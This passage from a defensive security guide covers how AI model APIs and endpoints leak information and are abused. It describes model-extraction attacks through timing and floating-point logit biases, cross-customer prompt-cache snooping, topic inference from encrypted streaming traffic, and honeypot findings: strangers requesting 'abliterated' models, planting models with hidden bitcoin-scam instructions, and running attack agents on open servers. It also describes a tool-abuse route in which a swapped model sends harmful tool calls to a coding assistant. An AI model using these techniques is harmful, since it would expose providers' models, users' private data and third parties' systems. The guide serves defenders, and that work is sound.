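The second part uses timing. If a prompt is long and the answer very short, the model spends most of its time reading. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers and hidden dimension $m$, Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time as

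$$T \approx \alpha + \beta L n^2 m$$

They find $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing open models whose design they know. Timing the unknown model on prompts of different lengths then gives the product of $L$ and $m$, and dividing by the estimated hidden dimension $m$ gives the number of layers $L$. An estimate of $m$ that is 20% too low makes the layer count 25% too high. A formula for a typical model design converts $L$ and $m$ into a total parameter count.

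On 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was wrong by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. For models above 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 53% on average, even assuming the attacker already knows the hidden dimension. When the whole attack was run on about 800 billion tokens, average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for size. Using a wrong hidden dimension should not make depth easier to estimate, so the two sets of figures probably cover different models.

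With an error of 53%, an attacker might estimate that a model with 30 billion parameters has as few as 14 billion or as many as 46 billion. Even an estimate this rough requires over $2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The attack uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method of Carlini and colleagues. The largest hidden dimension tested was 4,096, and larger ones require more samples.

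The timing part also requires the attacker to measure the known models on comparable hardware and software, or correct for the difference. One model family, Qwen 3.5, needed its own value of $\beta$. For models under 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and size were often over 100%.

NightVision cannot be used on GPT-6 Astra because the model returns no log-probabilities and accepts no temperature setting. Timing alone would reveal at most the product of its depth and hidden dimension. The design of a well-known open model is already public, so NightVision matters mainly to a company that keeps its own model's design secret and returns scores. Such a company would probably notice the attack, which involves 200 billion tokens of Braille and emoji.

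### Token biases and floating-point rounding

The 2024 attacks recover the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. If every logit for a prompt rises by the same amount, all the probabilities stay the same, so in exact arithmetic an attacker can't detect the shift with any number of queries.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. Chen and Gong used this to recover the missing amount in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026). They compare two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 to the same pair shifted down to 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give identical probabilities. The caller adds a bias of 2 to the first token and $4 + 3 \cdot 2^{-21}$ to the second. In exact arithmetic, this puts the second token ahead by a tiny margin in both cases.

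With the original pair, both sums are at or just above 32, where stored values are $2^{-18}$ apart, so the margin is rounded away and the tokens tie. With the shifted pair, both sums are just below 32, where the steps are half as large. The margin rounds up to one step, and the second token has the larger sum. If the server settles ties in favour of the first token, the caller sees a different token in each case and can tell the pairs apart.

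A series of such comparisons recovers both logits exactly in at most 52 queries, and the caller needs to see nothing except which token the model chose. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The server does this arithmetic in 32-bit format, converts each bias separately and rounds once when adding it.
- It always picks the highest-scoring token and settles ties in a fixed order.
- The same prompt always produces the same logits.
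- The caller knows roughly what range the logits are in.

Busy services often fail the third condition. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, got several slightly different outputs from OpenAI for the same request. But the conditions can hold in practice. Chen and Gong recovered logits from 11 public models in seven families. A version of the attack that searches for the range succeeded on all 128 test inputs with a small Qwen model on each of three server programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp).

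The practical gain for someone copying the model is modest. A caller can already use biases to get the differences between a prompt's logits, so one true logit is enough to work out the whole list. With enough such lists, Chen and Gong reconstructed the whole final layer of a very small model, again with its columns mixed together. They propose that the server subtract the largest logit from all the others before it adds any bias. This removes the shift in most cases, but callers can still get the differences between logits. An owner who can do without the bias option should remove it, which solves both problems.

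### Scores that describe the input

Scores can also contain information about the input that is unrelated to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three open models and asked each a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to guess other facts about the picture from the logits of the model's one-word answer.

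The two logits for "yes" and "no" revealed mainly things that affect the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. With more logits, the probes reliably predicted the size and material of the sphere, which the question never mentioned, and to some extent what else was in the picture. Most of these tests used more logits than any provider returns, so the researchers also simulated an interface that shows only the top 20. They filled in each missing logit with the lowest visible one and could still recover hidden details.

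This matters only if the person who sees the scores can't see the input. Someone who uploads a photo learns nothing new about it from the scores. But if a shop publishes a feed that answers "Is there a queue?" from a private camera and includes the top 20 scores, a viewer might learn something about the people in the queue. To train the probes, the viewer would need many similar labelled pictures and the same model's scores for them. The experiments covered short questions with one-word answers, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to the software company's long chat replies.

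The hidden vectors inside the models revealed nearly everything the researchers looked for. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input so that other programs can search or sort by meaning, and it is usually taken from these hidden vectors. An owner who publishes embeddings of private documents should therefore assume that they reveal much of what the documents contain. Anyone who has an embedding can often also learn the model's hidden dimension without an attack, by counting the numbers in it.

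### What honest callers do with scores

A broker can do more with a default probability of 0.17 than with "approve". On a loan of 10,000 euros, a 17% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1,700 euros, which the broker can compare with the interest. The lender's own staff may want to review by hand every application scored between 40% and 60%. Outsiders also need scores to check whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 17% of the applicants to whom it gives a 17% chance of default do default.

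None of these uses requires many decimals. Rounding to two decimals changes the expected loss on that loan by at most 50 euros. Staff can pick out applications in the 40% to 60% band just as well, and a calibration check usually groups applicants into bands anyway. Rounding therefore makes almost no difference to honest callers, but someone copying the model needs many more queries to reach the same accuracy.

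The conflict is more serious for language models. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should regard the leak as a feature, because it lets customers check which model they are paying for. The set of logit lists a model can produce is distinctive enough to serve as its signature. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has updated the final layer or switched to another model. A customer could also catch a company reselling somebody else's open model in breach of its licence, though light retraining would hide this.

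Carlini and colleagues treat the same leak as an attack to defend against, while conceding that learning one layer has no immediate practical consequences. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Finlayson and colleagues have the better case so far about the harm, because the 2026 attacks also recover only the final layer or rough estimates of size. Risks to people, such as the membership attack on fine-tuned models, are stronger reasons to withhold log-probabilities.

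The audit and the attack need the same long lists of logits, so an interface that allows the audit also allows the attack. An owner can give log-probabilities to named auditors and researchers and withhold them from everyone else. This makes the audit less reliable, because an owner who knows who the auditor is could serve them a different model. A small company with a chat page can accept a less reliable audit more easily than a provider with millions of customers can.

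### A default for each field

Leaving a field out of the documentation doesn't disable it. With language models, the caller often chooses which fields the response includes. OpenAI's API, for instance, returns log-probabilities when a request lists them in its `include` field. The gateway should therefore accept only a short list of request options and drop the rest. To test this, the owner can send a request from outside that asks for log-probabilities and sets a bias on one token, then check that neither option has any effect.

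| Field | Who needs it | What it gives away | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Every caller | The decision rule, after about 1,000 queries for 50 features | Return it, with a limit on queries |
| Rounded score | Callers who weigh risks or send doubtful cases to a person | Rough weights after 51 queries, better ones after more | Two decimals for callers who log in, none for anonymous callers |
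| Full-precision scores | The owner's own testers | Every weight of a 50-feature logistic regression after 51 queries | Keep internal |
| Log-probabilities | Developers who measure uncertainty, auditors, researchers | Membership in fine-tuning data, the hidden dimension, details of inputs the caller can't see | Off, except for named callers, and never together with a bias |
| Bias control | Developers who restrict a model's wording | Differences between logits, and from them the final layer, even without scores | Off, with a block-list for those who need one |
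| Embeddings | Developers of search and sorting tools | Much of the input's content, and often the hidden dimension | Off, unless embeddings are the product |
| Explanations | People affected by a decision, and reviewers | Possibly every weight in one response | The main reasons in words, for the person concerned |
| Model version | Callers who must reproduce a result or notice an update | The base model or the owner's plans, if the name is descriptive | A neutral identifier that changes with every update |

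## Testing what response times, shared caches and network traffic reveal

An owner who switches off every optional field still can't hide how long a response takes or how much text it contains. Callers can time their own requests. The time to first token depends mainly on how long the model takes to process the prompt, and the total time also depends on the length of the answer. Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, can see the size and timing of each packet in other people's traffic, even though encryption hides the words.

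Even the total response time can reveal private details, because it depends partly on how many tokens the answer contains. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) recounts a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that this number can depend on details such as the language a user wants a text translated into. Time to first token also helps with rough estimates of a model's depth, such as those Ellis and colleagues made. The lender's classifier is much less exposed, because it does the same 50 multiplications for every applicant.

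### How a cache reveals what somebody else sent

Before a language model answers, it computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt. In most chat models, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can store them and reuse them when a later prompt opens with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and each reuse is a cache hit. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the time to first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%. A hit requires an exact match of at least 1,024 tokens, starting from the first token, and further matching text counts in steps of 128 tokens.

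If customers share a cache, one of them can send a text and infer from a fast response that somebody else sent it recently. The response doesn't identify the sender, but Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that it could confirm that a leaked system prompt is genuine or that another customer is working on a particular document. The 1,024-token minimum offers little protection. They collected 17 public prompts that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor put before a user's request, and all were longer than that.

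### Seventeen providers in 2024

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account and timed the one-token response. For comparison, they timed responses to entirely new random prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, and counted a difference only if the probability of seeing it without a cache was below 1 in 100 million.

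Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. OpenAI shared an embedding model's cache across customers, but shared its chat model's cache only within an organization, as its documentation said. The cache hits also revealed the embedding model's basic design, which OpenAI hadn't published, because only one of the usual designs can reuse its work on the start of a text when the end changes.

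At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them. OpenAI now says that organizations don't share prompt caches, and Microsoft says Azure subscriptions don't either. Both normally clear a cache after 5 to 10 minutes without use, but Microsoft also offers to keep one for up to 24 hours, which gives an attacker much longer to test whether a text is cached.

### Gateways that merge their customers

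A provider that separates caches by account can't separate the customers of a gateway that forwards everyone's requests under one account, so those customers share a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly. Through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, accounts shared caches at all three providers, with hits on 100% of the cross-account tests for Groq and 4.8% for OpenAI. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider keys did not share caches.

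Sun and colleagues then examined five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer detect another's prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also tested 24 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter. Twelve showed cache sharing, one didn't, and the other 11 tests were inconclusive.

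This affects the software company, which runs LiteLLM in front of a single OpenAI account. Its system prompt comes first in every request, so a visitor can test only whether someone else's conversation continued from there with the same words. Because the cache matches text in 128-token steps, the test will usually miss a short question but can detect a pasted contract.

Reading an unknown text is much harder than confirming a known one. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover unknown text, partly because every guess puts the guesser's own text into the cache. Sun and colleagues recovered eight secret words in a row through a live gateway, but they had only four candidates for each word and needed 258 requests, including controls. They estimate that 2,048 candidates per word would take 98,370 requests. An attacker is therefore more likely to work out which name from a short list appears in a known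 form than to reconstruct a letter.

### A timing test for the owner

If the service reports cached tokens, four requests are enough to test whether two customers share a cache. Customer A sends a long random text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends a different random text. In Sun and colleagues' tests with OpenAI, a shared cache gave cached-token counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. With separate caches, the second count was also 0. If the count for A's repeat is 0, nothing was cached and the test needs repeating.

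Without that count, the owner has to compare timings:

1. For a "seen" timing, A sends a new random prompt of about 5,000 tokens. B then sends a prompt with the same first 95%, asks for one token and records the time.
2. For an "unseen" timing, B sends a completely new random prompt of the same length and records the time.
3. The owner mixes the two kinds in random order, so that a busy half-hour doesn't affect only one of them, and never reuses a prompt.

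Here are ten invented timings of each kind, in milliseconds:

| Prompt | Time to first token, sorted |
|---|---|
| Seen | 310, 325, 330, 340, 350, 355, 365, 380, 410, 520 |
| Unseen | 390, 430, 445, 460, 470, 480, 495, 510, 530, 560 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Gu and colleagues used, looks for the moment when the seen prompts are furthest ahead. After 385 milliseconds, eight seen prompts have been answered and no unseen ones, and the lead is never larger than eight. With $n$ timings of each kind and a largest lead of $k$, the probability of a lead at least that large without any caching is

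$$p = \binom{2n}{n+k} \Big/ \binom{2n}{n} = \frac{190}{184{,}756} \approx 0.001$$

That is good evidence of a shared cache, but an owner who tests dozens of models should expect an occasional result like it by chance. Ten timings of each kind cannot meet Gu and colleagues' stricter standard, because even perfect separation would occur by chance once in 184,756 tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a lead of about 68 is enough to meet it.

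The formula counts a difference only when the seen prompts get faster responses. Fahey's test evidently counted differences in either direction, so it recorded a detection for Groq when repeated prompts from one account took 0.77 seconds on average and new ones took 0.46. Groq's token counts showed that it was caching, but slower responses to repeated prompts are not evidence of caching.

The owner should first run the test using the same account to fill the cache and to time the responses. If that shows no difference, finding none between two customers' accounts is only weak evidence that they don't share a cache. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference for DeepSeek, even though its responses reported cache hits. They had to send each prompt 25 times to detect a difference in OpenAI's and Azure's embedding models, probably because each of several servers had its own cache. A test of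 a chat model cost at most $8.44.

Fahey reports no significant timing difference in the direct tests between accounts, with $p$ between 0.13 and 0.69, but the results table lists 0.0083 for Groq, where the supposedly uncached prompts were about a third faster. Groq reported no cached tokens in that test, so this may well be noise, but repeating the test with more timings would settle it.

### Separating caches or disguising hits

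Gu and colleagues suggested delaying responses to cache hits so that they take as long as misses. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing time. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why this fails. A server that skips the cached part of a prompt starts on the next request sooner, so every request in the queue moves forward. On the paper's test server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a hit by sending a few tiny requests after the test prompt and timing those instead.

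The snooper's score is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. Even when the hit itself was perfectly disguised, the snooper scored 0.96 to 0.99 on two common server programs. Lowering the score to 0.1 with random delays required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the size of the hit. Spreading requests over four servers without regard to their caches worked much better, lowering the score to between 0.02 and 0.11 for a single attempt, but it also makes legitimate cache hits rarer.

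The reliable remedy is a separate cache for each customer. An owner who runs vLLM can do this by adding a salt to each request. The salt becomes part of the cache's lookup key, so only requests with the same salt can match. The gateway should set the salt, because a caller who can choose it could use another customer's.

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches for each user to cost little, since different users rarely send the same long opening. That no longer holds for applications that put thousands of tokens of instructions before every request. Sun and colleagues modelled 5,713 such requests, and complete separation made them 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive. Sharing the cache only for the public instructions added 1.7% to 2.5% to the cost. That's the better design for the software company, whose visitors all have the same system prompt.

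The company can't fully separate its customers' caches at OpenAI, which separates caches by organization. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organization. In three trials at OpenAI, a gateway that gave each customer a secret routing key prevented cache hits between customers. Fahey warns that such a key only influences which server handles a request, so two customers can still end up on the same server. The company can also remove the cached-token count from its responses, which forces a snooper to rely on timing.

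### Recognizing a topic in encrypted traffic

Encryption adds a roughly constant amount to the length of a message, so if a service answers "yes" or "no", an observer can tell the two apart by the one-byte difference. Length doesn't distinguish "approve" from "decline", because both have seven letters. A chat service that streams its answer token by token reveals the length of each piece it sends and the pauses between pieces.

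McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could recognize a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timings. They asked 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, up to 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the traffic and tested them on wordings the classifiers hadn't seen. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and guessing gives roughly 50%. The best score for each model ranged from 71.2% for one of Amazon's models to 100% for Mistral Large. The paper reports 17 models above 98%, but its results table shows only 13 at 98% or more, and 17 above 97%. The classifiers relied mainly on packet sizes, since those given only the timings averaged about 70%.

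The most alarming result is that for 17 models an observer could find 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with 100% precision, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. McDonald and Bar Or caution that these figures are projections. The 100% precision means that there were no false alarms in the test, which probably included about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among that many would produce exactly the 10.5% precision that several models show when the observer tries to find half of the conversations. Even with none, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13%. At that rate, among 100,000 ordinary conversations and ten about money laundering, the observer might find two of the ten and wrongly flag nearly 130 others.

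The observer also needs to know which model the person is using and to collect training traffic from it. The experiment covered only one topic and single questions, and few of the Quora questions were probably about financial crime, so it doesn't show whether the classifier could tell money laundering from tax evasion. But more training data improved the results, and a long conversation would give an observer more traffic to analyze.

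### Padding, batching and fake packets

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed piece, as Cloudflare had done in 2024 after researchers reconstructed parts of answers from token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini:

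| Defence | Score without | Score with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data per token |
| Sending five tokens at a time (OpenAI's service) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Fake packets (OpenAI's service) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

The evidence is thin for their belief that padding probably makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk. In their main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini with no padding, so the difference between two rounds of data collection was larger than the effect of the padding. Batching looks more effective than the table suggests, because it helped GPT-4o mini unusually little. For most of the models they tried, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk.

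An owner whose users discuss illnesses or legal trouble can go further and send the whole answer at once. The observer then sees little more than one size and one delay, and padding can round the size up to one of a few fixed lengths. This takes no extra computing, but users may wait ten seconds or more before any text appears.

### Services with no encryption at all

When a service uses plain HTTP, anyone on the network path can read the prompts, the answers and any API key, and can change the answers, without analysing timing or traffic patterns. Hou and colleagues found 129,811 such services, just over 40% of the 320,102 in their survey. These are entries in a search index. Many no longer responded, and some may only redirect visitors to an encrypted address. The survey also found over 210,000 services without valid encryption metadata, but this is weaker evidence that traffic was unencrypted.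 More than 96,000 entries with no recorded encryption version were on port 443, the standard port for encrypted traffic, so the index probably just lacked the details.

Encryption also adds far less expense and delay than the other defences in this section. Certificates are free, and setting up an encrypted connection usually takes a fraction of a second, which is minor when the model needs several seconds to answer. Owners of Ollama servers can have a gateway handle the encryption. The gateway should refuse unencrypted API requests instead of redirecting them, because a program that receives a redirect has already sent its prompt and key unencrypted. To check this, the owner can send a request with an invented key to the `http://` address from outside the network and confirm that the connection fails.

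## Learning what strangers do with an open endpoint

How much an open endpoint matters depends on who finds it and what they try. Most public evidence on this comes from honeypots, decoy servers that also inflate counts of open endpoints. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy's model, so almost every request comes from someone searching or probing.

### What decoys miss

A honeypot records what visitors attempt, but its owner can't tell whether an attempt, such as a request for the password file, would have succeeded on a real server. The log also includes requests made without harmful intent. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys contact every address they can, and their requests for a model list look much like a thief's.

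Many decoys have no model behind them and return prepared text, and visitors have learned to test for this. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the most common test was a riddle asking how many sheep a farmer has left if he has 30 and all except 20 run away. The numbers changed every time, so a stored answer wouldn't fit, and a decoy programmed to subtract would answer 10 instead of 20. Visitors who get a wrong answer probably leave, so the log doesn't show what they would have done with a working model.

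Decoys also tend to be in data centres or universities, whereas SentinelLABS found 32% of exposed Ollama hosts on telecom and home networks.

### Eighty-four days on four decoys

Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, ran four decoy Ollama servers from June 29 to September 20, 2026, two at a hosting company in Frankfurt and two on the university's network. None had a model. At each location, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of each visitor's changes, repeated phrases on request and did simple sums. The four servers recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

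| What visitors requested | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the models or the service | 230,841 | 79.36% |
| Inference | 56,063 | 19.27% |
| Changes to the installed models | 3,983 | 1.37% |

A few programs sent much of this traffic. The median address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent 63,690 to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total.

Over half of the inference requests were arithmetic problems such as 7 times 8, which test whether a model answers. Others were instructions to repeat a number, reverse some random letters or reply to "hi". Only 51 were for code, and 19 were for harmful material such as drug recipes. Another 172 requests came with a system prompt instructing the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models. One possible reason is that dishonest sellers were charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one.

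Nearly all the attempts to change models were download requests, which came from only 45 addresses. Most named models that don't exist, apparently to test whether the server would attempt the download. Another 501 asked for "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. In 27 cases a visitor tried to create a model with hidden instructions to ask its users for bitcoin. Smaller numbers of visitors tried to read files, run code or get the model to use tools.

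Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to attack third parties. This is weak evidence that such use is rare, because a program that needs a model to plan its next step gets nothing useful from a server that can only repeat phrases and add numbers. About 69% of addresses came back to the more flexible decoys, compared with 63% for the decoys with fixed replies.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

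Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, ran its own decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions and describe a business with three stages:

1. Scanning programs search the internet for open endpoints and catalogue them.
2. Two to eight hours after public scanning activity, on average, other machines check the endpoints. They try placeholder keys, list the models and assess the quality of the replies.
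3. A website called silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

The targets included Ollama servers on the default port, OpenAI-compatible servers on port 8000, and test machines with public addresses. They also included customer-service chatbots without a login or rate limit. The software company's chat page could fit that description.

The stated period and daily average don't quite match. At 972 sessions a day, 35,000 sessions take 36 days, but a longer version under Cohen and Fogel's names gives the period as 40 days, which works out to 875 a day. The more serious problem is that the sources disagree about whose sessions these were. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* attributes all of them to the operation, while the longer version attributes them to several groups, including a separate campaign that made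 up 60% of the traffic by late January. The longer version gives no figure for silver.inc's share.

The evidence for the resale stage is also weak. The checking machine is in the same block of internet addresses as silver.inc, but Cohen and Fogel say the block belongs to a hosting company with thousands of abuse reports, so the company may have many unrelated criminal customers. They don't trace any endpoint from scan to sale. Buying access from silver.inc and reaching one of Pillar's decoys would have been much stronger proof.

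Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to someone using the alias Hecker. Neither they nor SecurityWeek report a reply from Hecker or silver.inc, so this remains Pillar's allegation. The resale trade is well documented, but the underground markets that Google Threat Intelligence Group describes deal in stolen credentials. It isn't clear how much of the supply comes from open endpoints.

### The same address in two reports

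GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* divides the notable activity into two campaigns.

In the first, visitors tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, a common way to test for a flaw. The attacks came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same software fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks the visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though perhaps not very scrupulous ones, since activity peaked over Christmas.

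The second campaign began on December 28. In eleven days, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of GreyNoise's total, and tried more than 73 models from all the major developers. Their prompts were harmless, most often "hi" or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise concludes that professionals were looking for misconfigured gateways to commercial models. This is plausible because an ordinary Ollama server doesn't have Claude or GPT-4o installed, while a gateway like the software company's can give access to a paid account.

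One of those two addresses, with 30,514 sessions, belongs to the machine that the longer Pillar report identifies as silver.inc's checker. The two reports therefore agree that this machine was testing endpoints on a large scale, but they aren't independent evidence of two operations. GreyNoise doesn't mention a marketplace.

| | Elzer and colleagues | Cohen and Fogel | GreyNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
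| Period | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 36 or 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Volume | 290,887 requests | 35,000 sessions | 91,403 sessions |
| Daily average | About 3,460 across four decoys | 875 or 972 | About 7,300 during the second campaign |
| Method | Sorted requests by route and content | Linked visitors to a marketplace through addresses and site details | Compared software fingerprints and the addresses' past activity |
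| Conclusion | Mostly automated exploration, with some real attacks | An organized resale business | One campaign probably research, the other professional reconnaissance |

The volumes can't be ranked, because neither company defines "session" and one session may contain many requests. The Danish figure works out to 866 requests per decoy per day. Elzer and colleagues also cite HIVE-AI, a decoy system run by Yáñez and Tobón, which recorded 834 a day over 20 days. The similarity between the two rates may be a coincidence, because a handful of programs send so much of the traffic.

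### How soon the first visitor arrives

Lenhard gives the time between a decoy's launch and its first visitor, which these three reports do not. Vectoral, the fraud-detection company that published the study, launched 14 decoys in late October 2026, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Lenhard's conclusion that scanners find an open server "within minutes" is stronger than this result supports. The five-hour figure is also for the first such request to any of the 14 decoys, so a single server would usually go longer before receiving one.

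*Hollama* (imfht, 2025) is a developer's record of a decoy Ollama server. The first decoy went online on February 17, 2025, and the first visitor came early the next morning. That visitor requested the front page, then returned five hours later and requested the list of models.

The Danish data are consistent with both. Each decoy had between 717 and 1,423 different visitors in 84 days, so a new address appeared every 1.4 to 2.8 hours on average. The first visit to a new server might take longer, because some visitors find their targets in search engines that haven't listed it yet.

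An owner should therefore expect a visit within about a day, and quite possibly within a few hours. A server opened by mistake over lunch may go unnoticed, but after a whole night it's safer to assume that someone has connected to it. A server on an unusual port or with only an IPv6 address may stay unnoticed for longer. Pillar's interval of two to eight hours isn't directly comparable, because it starts with public scanning rather than the server's launch.

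### What visitors want

Visitors usually start by checking that a server is running, then which models it has, then what those models can do, according to Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI*. Between February and June 2026, Zenity's decoys recorded about 60,000 simple checks from 235 addresses and about 31,000 requests for model lists from roughly 1,000 addresses. Zenity suspects a malicious campaign but acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques.

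Vectoral's decoys recorded 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three-quarters (76.5%) of the requests were for model lists, versions and similar details, close to the Danish share. But only about 6% of Vectoral's visitors asked a model to generate anything, compared with at least 36% in Denmark. Vectoral's decoys seem to have attracted many programs that search any web server, not just those hosting models, for passwords or known flaws. The lender should expect the same programs, but it can learn little else from these studies because all the decoys imitated language-model services.

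A few visitors went on to use the model for attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three who connected their own agents to decoys in March 2026. Two of the agents were designed to break into computer systems, and one of these had instructions to test a real company's website. On June 12, Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed someone using an open Ollama server to make decisions for a similar attack program. Markovic reports another agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These cases don't show how common such use is, but a company's open server could be used to attack someone else.

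Scans of real servers can show some things that decoys can't. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Rapid7, which read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. It found signs of strangers on 4,209 of them (54.8%). The most common sign, on 3,091 servers, was a model name that looked like a marker, and some had been there since June. Another 1,190 servers listed models called `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` or `claude-3-opus`, which were probably small models under false names. This fits the system prompts in the Danish study, and resale is again one possible explanation.

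Even this scan doesn't measure harm. Researchers may have left some of the markers, and the file paths in model names on 55 servers don't prove that anyone obtained the files. The scan also misses visitors who used an existing model without adding their own, or who added one and later deleted it.

### Endpoints that can use tools or read documents

When an endpoint only returns text, strangers can still run up the owner's bill, read whatever the endpoint reveals from its context, or use its answers against other people. If the model can also call tools, they may gain some of the owner's access to files, databases and other systems.

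The danger depends on which program runs the tool. A language model can't open a file itself. It writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and a program carries it out. Some visitors to the Danish decoys sent descriptions of tools for reading and writing files. On an ordinary Ollama server, the visitor's own program would have to run those tools, so the owner's files would be safe.

Suppose, however, that the software company lets its chat model look up orders, and runs the lookup tool on its own server:

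1. A stranger asks about order 5012.
2. The model writes a request for that order.
3. The company's program retrieves it with the company's database password.
4. The program adds the result to the model's context, and the model includes it in its answer.

The database checks only the company's password, which may give access to every order, so the stranger gets that access without stealing the password. Telling the model not to discuss other people's orders is weak protection, as the experiments with secret PINs showed. If the tool can also issue refunds or run commands, the stranger can do damage as well as read data. The remedy is still for the program to check the customer's permissions first, but it can't do that for anonymous callers.

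Many tools are now available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. An open MCP server is particularly dangerous because a caller can invoke its tools directly, without getting a model to do it. According to Cohen and Fogel, such servers connect to file systems, databases, command lines and cloud services, among other things. The separate campaign in Pillar's data searched for MCP servers.

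Many of Vectoral's visitors also probed for MCP and similar tool servers. Lenhard's table lists 2,161 such addresses, more than three times as many as asked for generated text. The figure appears as 2,161 requests in the accompanying text, but the table gives their share as 1.4%, which would be about 6,000 requests, so 2,161 is probably the number of addresses.

Document search carries a similar risk. A support bot that searches internal files puts matching passages into the model's context, and anyone who can question the bot may be able to extract them. Cornelißen reports that 28% of the open servers in Rapid7's scan had embedding models, and that Rapid7 suspects many of these are connected to internal documents. The suspicion is reasonable, but an embedding model doesn't store the documents, so someone who can reach only the model gets numbers for text they already have. The owner needs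 to check whether the search service is also open.

Tools can also extend an attack to machines that aren't exposed to the internet. Lenhard describes visitors who tried to replace the model a decoy was serving, and Elzer and colleagues recorded 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an official one. Suppose a developer's coding assistant relies on an open Ollama server, and a stranger replaces the server's model with an altered one of the same name. The assistant may receive harmful tool requests and, unless it asks for approval, run them on the developer's laptop. An owner deciding which open endpoint to close first should therefore consider the programs that act on each endpoint's answers as well as the tools it can call.

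## Estimating what anonymous use can cost

A request to a decoy endpoint costs its owner almost nothing because there is usually no model behind it. The cost of the same request to a real endpoint depends on how the owner pays for computing, and the owner can estimate the likely range in advance.

### Paying by the token

The software company pays OpenAI for every token, so the daily cost of strangers' requests is

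$$C = 86{,}400 \times r \times (n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests per second, $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens per request, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per input token and per output token. A day has 86,400 seconds.

The table covers output only and assumes a price of $10 per million tokens.

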